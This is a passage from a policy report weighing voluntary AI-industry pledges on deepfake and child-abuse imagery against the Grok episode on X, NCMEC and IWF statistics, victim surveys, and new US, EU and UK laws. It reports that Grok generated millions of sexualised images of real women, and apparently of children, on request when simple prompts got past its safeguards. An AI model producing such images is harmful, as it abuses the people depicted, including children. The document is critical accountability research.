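| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January, sorted with an AI tool | 65 per cent were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 images appeared to show sexualised children, or about 23,000 |
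| AI Forensics | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing; 2 per cent showed people who looked under 18, in any clothing |

Sampling error is small for the largest estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 in a sample of 20,000, which puts the total within about 30,000 of 3 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

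According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted any image of a photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the requests. The 3 million therefore include images of invented people and of users who wanted pictures of themselves, so the figure is not a count of NCII. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 images of children CSAM, but some pictures of children in swimwear may fall short of the legal definition. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported worse material, including topless pictures of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok.

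Musk sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust the Center because of the lawsuit can use the newspaper's figure, which is still very large, though lower partly because it covers only women.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The first restriction cut the number of images sharply, but paying users could still make them. Verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics, which concluded that X had "monetized the restriction".

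After stronger safeguards took effect, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from around half to below 10 per cent by 13 or 14 January. But the new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual content in private. Holyrood reported that 29 of the Center's 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January.

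The best later check is a study by Fontana and colleagues, who sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. Of the conversations they could analyse, about 50,000 included an image generated by Grok. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised edits of real people, made on request. After human checks, the researchers estimated that the true figure was about 3 per cent of the 50,000, or 1,500 conversations. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

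Comparing this 3 per cent with the Center's 65 per cent doesn't measure the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues counted only requests for non-consensual images. But the abuse continued, with about 40 cases a day in their sample alone more than a month after X announced its fix. The estimate may be slightly low, because the model could not retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those for breaking its rules.

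In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### The companies' own account

In January X put the responsibility on users, saying that it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with the police. Its fullest defence came on 23 November 2026, after two American states sued. A spokesperson for SpaceX's AI business called protecting children "non-negotiable" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The spokesperson said that abusers had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", that the company had acted promptly to tighten them, and that classifiers now screen every prompt and finished image.

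Some of this is plausible, since the fall in mid-January shows that the company did tighten its controls. The claim about circumvention is much weaker, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough during the surge. "Promptly" is also generous, since X took two weeks from Musk's bikini post to restrict paying users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that during those two weeks Musk laughed at the altered images and praised the growth in X's users.

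### Which promises the companies broke

| Promise | Who made it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Address deceptive election content (election accord) | X | No breach; the commitment ended in 2024 |
| Compare content with StopNCII's hashes and review matches | X | Unproven |
| Stress-test models and guard products against child abuse (child-safety principles) | Neither | No breach possible |
| Identify risks from CSAM and NCII (EU code) | xAI | Unproven, but a serious case to answer |
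| Stop @grok from putting real people in revealing clothing | X, on its own, in January 2026 | Not fully kept |

Most of these pictures would have fallen outside the accord even if it had still been in force. A fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, for example, is abusive but doesn't mislead anyone about an election.

Grok's production of abusive images does not by itself show that X broke its StopNCII promise, because a picture Grok has just made has not yet been hashed. X would have broken the promise if a victim had hashed one of the fakes and X had then failed to check for copies. Nobody has published evidence either way. *Programme Partners* also describes partners as helping to combat this abuse across their services. X has plainly failed in that broader aim, since its own chatbot produces the images, but the description sets no specific requirement that X could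 have broken.

xAI's promise under the EU code fits the episode best, because the company had agreed to identify exactly these risks. To show that it kept the promise, xAI would need an assessment of the image editor dated before the launch. AI Forensics urged the EU's AI Office, which can investigate on the basis of these commitments, to do so.

X's legally required risk reports don't show whether anyone had assessed the feature. X (2025) wrote in August 2025 that all products go through safety checks before deployment and that its ban on CSAM covers AI-made images. But Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although in her view the law required them to. X had rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

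X therefore fell short most clearly on the promise it made after the harm. That promise was specific enough for outsiders to test, and the February and March sample shows that the measures sometimes failed. On a generous reading, X promised to put measures in place, not that they would always work.

### How X handled reports in 2024

X's rules banned non-consensual nudity, including sexual deepfakes, long before Grok could edit photos. To test whether X enforced the ban, a University of Michigan team generated nude images of five invented women and checked that none resembled a real person (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*). The team posted 50 copies from ten new accounts, five per account. It reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and the other five accounts' posts as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright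 Act, a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

| | Copyright report | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | None removed |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. X tended to deal with images in batches, so the 50 posts were not independent, but even if each account is counted as a single case, a split this complete would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

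The experiment has limits. All the images showed young white women, the accounts were new, and the posts averaged only about eight views, so X may have treated them as unimportant. The copyright reports also contained more detail, because X had asked for it in a trial run. None of this justifies ignoring 25 reports from women who said the nude pictures were of them.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a working complaints system. It helps only people who own the photo, usually because they took it, and X passes the complainant's name and address to whoever posted the image. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports the lead researcher's conclusion that legal pressure works and "platform goodwill doesn't". That is fair for X in 2024 but too broad for platforms in general, since Reddit acted on about half of such reports in early 2025.

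The experiment is also relevant to StopNCII, which X joined a year later, because X still has to apply its own rules to a picture after a hash match, and that step failed here. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh wrote that X had found no violation after a complaint about a nudify advertisement and had also blocked his organisation's research. Repeating the Michigan test now would show whether membership, or the removal duty that took effect in May 2026, has changed X's behaviour.

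### What it cost X with its partners

SWGfL responded publicly within about two weeks of the surge with *AI Abuse Using Grok Shows Why Legal Protections Have Completely Fallen Behind*. The charity condemned the situation, called it a failure of enforcement, and urged X to make full use of StopNCII and report back on the hashes. It did not announce a suspension, and it praised X's involvement as a sign of willingness. SWGfL had a good reason not to expel X, since that would have deprived victims of whatever matching X does, but X could also see that membership carried little risk.

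Apple and Google had more power because they distribute the Grok and X apps. Both companies' rules prohibit nudify apps, and both had removed others. Engadget reported that neither had removed Grok by late January, despite an open letter from 28 advocacy groups. Payment companies, by contrast, had forced Civitai, a much smaller business, to change within days.

By not acting, Google may also have broken its own pledge. The child-safety principles it had signed include a promise to remove services used to nudify pictures of children from its platforms. Google could answer that Grok is a general chatbot with a badly guarded feature, not a nudify service. That distinction is reasonable for most chatbots, but it was hard to defend in the first week of January, when people were openly using Grok on children's photos.

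### Regulators and courts

Most of the consequences came from governments. France opened an investigation on 2 January. On 12 January Ofcom began investigating X, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a stress test for the law. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission had already fined X €120 million for other breaches of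 the act. In the meantime, the EU has banned nudify apps.

In the United States, three teenagers in Tennessee sued over sexual images, some made from school yearbook and homecoming photos. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that several plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from their childhood photos. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, and their cases have barely begun. Oregon is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

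Oregon's case shows how a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. The state is suing under its consumer-protection law, arguing that X's "zero tolerance" policy and xAI's own rules misled the public about Grok's safety. It also cites the rise in X and xAI's combined reports to NCMEC, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. That rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both. More damagingly, fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

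When they wrote, neither Silverman nor Vergnolle reported a penalty for the image episode in any of these cases. But SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing, according to Clubic.

### Did the pledges fail, or did they work on everyone else?

The episode could mean that pledges fail because a large firm can stay out. Even if all eleven signatories of the child-safety principles had kept every promise, X would still have carried millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks. Conger and colleagues compare this with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and images aren't equivalent, but the gap is so wide that the number of signatories is a very poor measure of coverage.

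X and xAI had already promised to identify these risks, joined the image-matching scheme and written rules against the content, so also signing the child-safety principles might have changed little. The principles would at least have required stress-testing and public progress reports, and Thorn could have asked about the image editor. But xAI could have declined a gap analysis, as most of the large signatories did.

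The more hopeful view is that the pledges worked, since most signatories launched nothing like it. *Grok'd*, from the British research group Centre for Information Resilience, notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image generator have been "far less visibly abused at scale", and suggests that even their basic safeguards can be effective. OpenAI and Google had both signed the child-safety principles.

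There is stronger evidence that the safeguards worked than that the pledge did. OpenAI and Google described the principles in 2024 as continuing what they already did, and Runway built similar protections without signing. Companies that were already cautious probably found it easier to sign. The comparison also makes ChatGPT look slightly better than it should, because its conversations are private and Grok's were public, so outsiders would see less of any abuse on ChatGPT.

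The pledge may still affect X indirectly. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked protections the state calls industry standard, including testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Signatories of the child-safety principles promised much the same. If the court accepts Oregon's list, it will hold X to much of what its competitors volunteered to do, even though the company never signed the principles.

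## Measuring whether the abuse fell

Abuse can get worse even when companies keep their pledges, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to them. Finding out whether the abuse fell, and whether the pledges caused the change, therefore requires figures on the abuse itself. The most commonly quoted figures are counts of reports, which are a poor guide to how much abuse occurs.

### Why reports can rise while abuse falls

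A platform's report count rises when it searches harder, as with removals of election fakes. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 abusive images and finds 20 per cent of them, so it reports 2,000. A year later it hosts 6,000, but a better detector finds half, so it reports 3,000. Reports have risen by 50 per cent although the number of abusive images has fallen by 40 per cent.

Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC's CyberTipline hotline rose by 323 per cent in 2025, which NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes partly to a 2024 law requiring companies to report such trafficking.

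A falling count is no easier to interpret. Companies sent the CyberTipline 61.8 million files in 2025, against the more than 104 million that Thorn reported for 2023. That could mean less abuse, less searching, more encrypted messages or fewer duplicates. (More than half of the images that companies sent in 2025 were duplicates.)

A better measure would examine the same kind of people or posts in the same way each time. It would also use a rate, such as abusive images per 10,000 posts, so that a platform doesn't look worse merely because it has grown. To find out whether a pledge made the difference, researchers also need to compare the companies that signed with similar ones that didn't.

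Suppose abusive images fall from 20 to 12 per 10,000 posts on signatories' sites, and from 20 to 16 on other sites. The rate on signatories' sites fell by 8, but it would probably have fallen by 4 without the pledge, so the pledge explains at most the other 4. If abusers moved from signatories' sites to other sites, as many of Civitai's deleted models moved to Hugging Face, the comparison would overstate the pledge's effect.

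### AI-generated abuse material since 2023

No published figure on AI-generated CSAM meets this standard. The two main series come from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). IWF analysts search for abuse material and also take reports from the public.

| Period | NCMEC: reports linked to generative AI | IWF: realistic AI images | IWF: realistic AI videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | – | – |
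| 2024 | 67,000 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The NCMEC figures are from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The IWF figures up to 2025 are from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 image count is a two-year total of 15,036 minus the other numbers.

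In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, about 40 per cent more according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). But 2025 was a low year for still images, about a third below 2024. The half-year figure is slightly lower than the total for 2024, though the full-year total for 2026 would be well above 2024's if the second half matched the first.

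Videos account for part of this. The IWF's analysts think that offenders moved from still images to video in 2025, when several open-source video models came out. Images and videos combined rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to 8,029 in 2025, a much smaller increase than for videos alone. The IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look.

AI-generated images made up 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. This counts only images the IWF found, so the share among all abuse images could differ.

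Children in the UK can also report images of themselves to the Report Remove service. Under-18s sent it 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, against 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have come from ordinary photo editing, and reports may have risen partly because more children had heard of the service. But a platform's detector can't inflate this count, so it is better evidence of a real increase than NCMEC's total.

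### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC's figure for 2025 is 22 times the one for 2024, mostly because of Amazon. The company scanned billions of files from the public web before training its AI models, and removed and reported 1,098,047 that looked like known CSAM. Its staff later reviewed them and, according to Amazon, confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. The company then withdrew the other 99.6 per cent of the reports as false positives.

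The CyberTipline form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for very different reasons. An AI-made abuse image, a user's request for one, and an old photograph in a training set could all look the same in the statistics. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, describes the resulting confusion. By mid-2025 NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-linked reports, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and the New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but none of Amazon's reports involved one. Pfefferkorn notes that even the press release for a Senate bill repeated the misunderstanding.

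Investigators could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports. They normally need the image, an account and some idea of where the offender is, and the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said Amazon had given "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). A filter that scans web pages can't identify a suspect, but it could record the web address, which would let NCMEC ask the host to remove the image. Amazon has since supplied the addresses for the 4,376 confirmed files, and NCMEC saw significant improvement in its reports in early 2026.

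Other companies had the same problem as Amazon. More than half of the reports from xAI, and from the child-safety signatory Invoke, lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

Amazon linked its scanning to the pledge, saying in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it took a "deliberately cautious approach" in accordance with the child-safety principles. Most of the apparent increase in abuse therefore came from one signatory's effort to keep its promise to clean its training data.

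The caution made sense for removing images but not for reporting them. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting a million harmless pictures from a dataset of billions, so a very sensitive filter is right there. But a million unchecked reports can burden a hotline that also handles children in immediate danger, and the principles asked for reports of *confirmed* CSAM. Amazon could have removed everything suspicious and reported only what its reviewers had checked.

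Without Amazon's reports, the total for 2025 is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure. But Amazon's AI division also sent 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If that year's AI-linked total included them, a fair comparison would exclude them too, and the increase would be about elevenfold.

EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that the remaining 400,000 are tips, not victims or images. In NCMEC's breakdown, about 145,000 involved people using AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt, 30,000 involved people who uploaded a file and typed instructions, and 7,000 involved people who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. Other companies' training data accounted for 12,000. In another 133,000, NCMEC couldn't tell what part AI had played.

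NCMEC's own staff have labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated since 2023, while the companies that sent them in had flagged just over 11,000. Some fakes are hard to recognise, but the gap is large, and companies have been able to flag such files on the reporting form since October 2023. This is one of the few outside checks of companies' labels against the files themselves.

### What Lantern counts

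Lantern is a programme through which companies warn each other about suspected child abuse, run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. The group's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports more than 350,000 enforcement actions since the programme's launch in 2023. Its *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives about 77,000 for 2025 alone, made up of 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

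An action counts when a company receives a warning (a "signal"), investigates, finds a breach of its own rules and acts on it. The total leaves out anything the company that sent the warning had already done. Reporting is voluntary, and 26 companies took part, so the total is a minimum. One offender with five accounts can be counted five times.

The yearly trend is weak evidence of whether abuse fell. The number of active companies nearly doubled in 2025, and they shared almost as many signals that year as in all previous years combined, but there were far fewer actions than the roughly 277,000 in the earlier period. The Tech Coalition expects such changes to reflect how companies process signals and record results.

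Companies shared nearly a million signals through Lantern in 2025, but only 5,641 were AI-related, up from 327 the year before. Social media companies supplied all of the AI-related signals as web addresses, most of which led to nudify services. Lantern is useful evidence that companies cooperate, but its headline total shows almost nothing about whether AI-generated abuse fell.

### Surveys of victims and offenders

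Surveys avoid most of the problems with report counts because they ask a sample of people what happened to them, whether or not anyone detected or reported it.

| Survey | People asked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* (2025) | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | 1 in 17 teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them |
| UNICEF, with ECPAT and INTERPOL | Children in 11 countries | At least 1.2 million had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year; in some countries 1 child in 25 |
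| Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* | More than 7,000 people in Australia, the UK and the US | 3.2 per cent had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes |

Another survey, of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, found that 2.2 per cent had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8 per cent had made, shared or otherwise taken part in it. The survey that Hedrih reports found 3.2 per cent had been victims, but this doesn't show an increase, because that survey covered fewer countries and also counted threats. Thorn's and UNICEF's figures aren't directly comparable either, since UNICEF asked only about the past year. Surveys of victims also miss any fakes the victims don't know about.

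Surveys also show that hotlines miss many cases. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that only 34 per cent of the young victims surveyed had told a parent. Presumably fewer had told a company or the police.

Someone would have to ask the same questions again to show that the abuse fell. If Thorn repeated its survey with 1,200 new teenagers, the figure would have to drop from about 6 per cent to about 4 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation. A pledge that reduced the abuse by a tenth would be worthwhile, but a survey of that size would almost certainly miss the effect.

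### A quiet election year

The accord's signatories feared that deepfakes would disrupt the 2024 elections, but no deepfake is known to have decided a national one. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the cases that the magazine Wired had collected from around the world that year. They judged that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to imitate without AI, using the sort of ordinary editing that the accord did not cover. Because the study includes only cases that Wired noticed, it is better evidence of how people used deepfakes than of how many there were.

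A year without a disastrous deepfake is weak evidence that the accord worked, because such disasters are rare anyway. Suppose the chance of one in 2024 was 10 per cent if the accord had no effect and 5 per cent if it worked. A year without one would then be 90 per cent likely in the first case and 95 per cent likely in the second. Someone who began with even odds that the accord worked should move only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

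The 2024 tests of image generators are also evidence against crediting the accord, because people who wanted a convincing fake could still get one after the signing. The better explanation for the quiet year may be that few of them needed AI to make one.

NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms across 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes. X accounted for 57 per cent of the appearances, and 17 of the claims began there. But the tracker includes false claims made without AI and doesn't measure how many voters saw them. Comparing 2026 with 2024 wouldn't isolate the accord's effect even with perfect counts, because the accord had expired and image generators had improved in between.

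### Did the pledges reduce harm?

The best evidence that the pledges reduced abuse comes from particular interventions. Amazon kept 4,376 confirmed abuse images out of its training data and cited the pledge as a reason. Bing acted on more than a quarter of a million images through StopNCII, so people could no longer find them through its search. Voluntary cooperation can also lead to arrests. In one case the Tech Coalition describes, Twitch shared signals through Lantern that led Meta to the Facebook account of a British football coach who appeared to be abusing boys online, and police arrested him. Meta might never have looked at the account without those signals.

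A supporter can add that rising totals don't refute any of this. Cheap video models and nudify apps would probably have increased the abuse whatever the signatories did, and a pledge might still have slowed the rise. The IWF's finding that open-source models drew in offenders fits this, because signatories can't control most copies of such models. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* says that the best safeguards stop abuse before it happens, which makes their effect "inherently difficult to measure".

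No measure of AI-generated abuse shows a clear fall since 2024, apart from the IWF's dip in still images, which coincided with a jump in videos. Several signatories said at the launch that they were continuing existing work, so they would have prevented some of the same abuse without a pledge. Amazon was already a large reporter of suspected CSAM in 2024, which makes it hard to tell how much of its scanning was due to the pledge it signed that April.

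People could also still find the tools. Of the 1,200 young people Thorn surveyed, 2 per cent, or about 24, said they had made deepfake nudes. Most of them had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, where signatories had promised to remove nudify services that target children. The group is small, but its answers agree with what researchers found when they searched those places themselves.

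The pledges probably prevented some harm on the services of companies that took them seriously, but so far there is no good evidence that they reduced total harm. Any stronger claim, in either direction, depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the pledges.

### Data that would settle it

| What to find out | Data needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the abuse falling? | The same survey questions, put to a new random sample every year | Thorn, governments |
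| Where is it falling? | The abusive share of randomly chosen public posts on each service | Platforms, or researchers with access |
| Do signatories' tools make less of it? | The tool behind each fake, where investigators can identify it | The IWF, NCMEC, police |
| Did the pledge change what companies did? | Dated records of when and why each company approved a safeguard | The companies |

Thorn's yearly survey of about 1,000 American minors comes closest to what is needed. *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) counts deepfake nudes among the sexual experiences it covers. The survey would be much more useful for this purpose with a larger sample and a separate yearly figure for deepfakes. Adults would need a separate survey, because most research on intimate image abuse uses samples that don't represent the population, and most of it comes from four English-speaking countries.

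The companies' own records would be the best evidence for separating a pledge's effect from other causes. If a company had approved its training-data filter in 2023, the 2024 pledge can't have caused it. But if meeting minutes show that managers funded the filter in May 2024 because they had to write a progress report, the filter can be credited to the pledge. Companies could release these records without identifying victims or revealing how a filter works.

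## Comparing pledges with law and technical standards

Nobody yet knows how much abuse the pledges prevented, but they can be compared with law, because governments have since turned several of the same promises into legal duties.

| Duty | Source of the duty | Who is covered | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take down intimate images | StopNCII (voluntary) | Companies that join | None | None | No outside body |
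| | Take It Down Act (US) | Public sites and apps built mainly on users' posts, and sites that regularly publish NCII | 48 hours after a valid request, since 19 May 2026 | $53,088 per violation | Federal Trade Commission |
| Stop AI tools making fake nudes and abuse images | Child-safety principles (voluntary) | Eleven signatories; for nudify services, only those used on children | None | None | Thorn collects reports but doesn't audit them |
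| | AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Anyone who sells, supplies or uses such a system in the EU | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National and EU regulators |
| Mark AI output | Election accord (voluntary) | 27 signatories | End of 2024 | None | No outside body |
| | AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Providers of generative AI in the EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | National and EU regulators |

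The EU dates and fines come from Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI regulation. On paper, the law is stricter than the pledge in every row of the table. But each law covers less than the table suggests, and in places less than the pledge.

### Removing images on request

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets separate rules for people who publish intimate images and for the platforms that carry them. Someone who publishes such an image without consent can go to prison for up to two years if it shows an adult, or three if it shows a minor. The offence covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a genuine image, so crude fakes may fall outside it. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and shows it to nobody.

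Platforms have a simpler duty, which is to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or a representative. The request must be signed, identify the image and its location, and include a statement of good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies.

The Act is far better for a victim whose picture is already on a site that never joined StopNCII, which also sets its partners no deadline and lets them apply their own rules. StopNCII is better for someone who is being threatened with a picture, because a victim can open a case before anything is posted, and that one case reaches every partner. Under the Act, victims have to find the image first and write to each platform separately. The Act's requirement to remove identical copies also doesn't extend to cropped ones, though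 a perceptual hash might still match them.

Bing's hash matching, and the matching Google has announced for Search, may go further than the Act requires, because a search engine doesn't obviously fit the definition of a service that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator that enforces the platform duties, seems to see the two as complementary. Its guide for businesses suggests that platforms hash the images they remove and share the hashes of adults' images with StopNCII so that "other platforms can prevent the same content from appearing". The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* gave large platforms the same advice. The FTC is therefore relying on a voluntary tool that the Act gives it no power to require.

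Under the Act, a platform's safest course is to remove any picture it is asked to remove, because it risks a fine for leaving an abusive picture up and is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. Congress gave the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. StopNCII handles this problem better, since its partners are supposed to look at a match before acting.

### Enforcement since May 2026

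In the week before the duty began, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on 19 May, the first day of enforcement, and told businesses to be ready to demonstrate compliance. None of the three voluntary schemes requires its members to be ready to do this.

A day later the agency sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites that appeared to have no process for victims to request removal (FTC, 2026). The letters focused on removal because the Act regulates the publication of images and does not ban the tools that make them. As far as the removal duty goes, a nudify site could add a request form and keep selling fake nudes.

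Platforms face the threat of a fine, but the FTC does not appear to have announced a penalty against any of them by early December 2026. In September it was still explaining to the public how to report a platform that ignores a request. Six months is not long for a regulator to investigate and bring a case.

X removed none of the 25 images that the University of Michigan team reported as non-consensual nudity in 2024. If 25 real victims sent valid requests today and X ignored them all, the maximum penalty would be about $1.3 million (25 × $53,088). X could afford that, but a platform that ignored thousands of requests would face a much larger penalty.

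Prosecutors have moved faster than the FTC. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* announced the first seizure of web domains under the Act. The two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, had carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. Italian police had alerted U.S. authorities, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. Voluntary pledges provide no power to seize domains or arrest suspects.

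### The EU bans the tools

The EU banned the tools themselves. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, added two kinds of AI system to the Act's list of prohibited practices: those that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and those that make CSAM. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both bans took effect on 2 December.

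Unlike the child-safety principles, the ban protects adults as well as children and applies whether or not a company ever promised anything.

The EU ban also covers general-purpose products, including chatbots like Grok that had a badly guarded feature but arguably fell outside the pledge's wording. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without "adequate technical safeguards" against making this material, such as abuse detection.

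It is still unclear how good a safeguard has to be. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so the ban took effect before companies had final guidance on it. Consent is especially difficult because a provider can't easily tell whether the person in an uploaded photo agreed to the edit. Until the guidelines settle this, "adequate" will leave some of the same room for interpretation that "appropriate" left in the pledges, but a regulator, and eventually a court, will decide what it means.

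### Marking AI output

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark what their generators produce in a machine-readable form. In the first commitment of the election accord, companies promised only to be "working toward" this, and under a similar child-safety principle, signatories would only consider watermarking. The Act keeps one familiar qualification, requiring marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

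The machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires need not be visible. By the Brennan Center's October tests, Gemini no longer had a visible watermark but kept an invisible one, so it could probably still comply. Article 50 also requires businesses and campaigns that publish deepfakes to disclose them. It does not require social networks to look for the marks and show users a label, so these later steps, where signals often get lost, remain largely voluntary.

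### Britain's mixture

The UK has tied its rules more closely to the voluntary tool, StopNCII, than either the US or the EU has. Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act recommend that services match images against hashes, and a service that doesn't follow a recommended measure has to meet its legal duty some other way. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. StopNCII supplies a list of hashes that services can use, so a British service that joins the scheme may now be doing so to comply with the law.

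The Crime and Policing Act bans possession of AI models optimised to make CSAM, so it also applies to an offender with a copy at home, whom no industry pledge can bind. The ban would presumably not cover ordinary open-weight generators that can make such images but aren't optimised to do so, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### From the principles into standards

Technical standards fall between pledges and law. Thorn says it has incorporated its principles into three documents, which differ a good deal in force.

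IEEE is drafting a Recommended Practice on child safety across the life of an AI model. Thorn led the effort to set up the working group in 2024, and in September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to ballot, a formal vote by a wider pool of reviewers, as Portnoff and Simpson reported. IEEE does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, but ballots can take several rounds of comments, so the wait doesn't mean the draft is in trouble. IEEE uses *should* for what companies do under its recommended practices and reserves *shall* for full standards, so an auditor could use the finished text as a checklist, but no company would have to hire one.

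NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 100-4, a report on reducing the risks of synthetic content, including AI-generated CSAM. The report is closer to a survey of techniques than a standard, although Thorn, which gave early feedback on it, calls it a standard. Companies are not required to follow it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most weight. Thorn takes some credit for two of its rules. One requires developers to document how they remove CSAM from training data, and the other requires them to treat CSAM as a systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the most serious dangers of large models. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't sign must still meet the legal duties behind it. The documentation rule lets a regulator ask for evidence that companies could keep private under the pledge.

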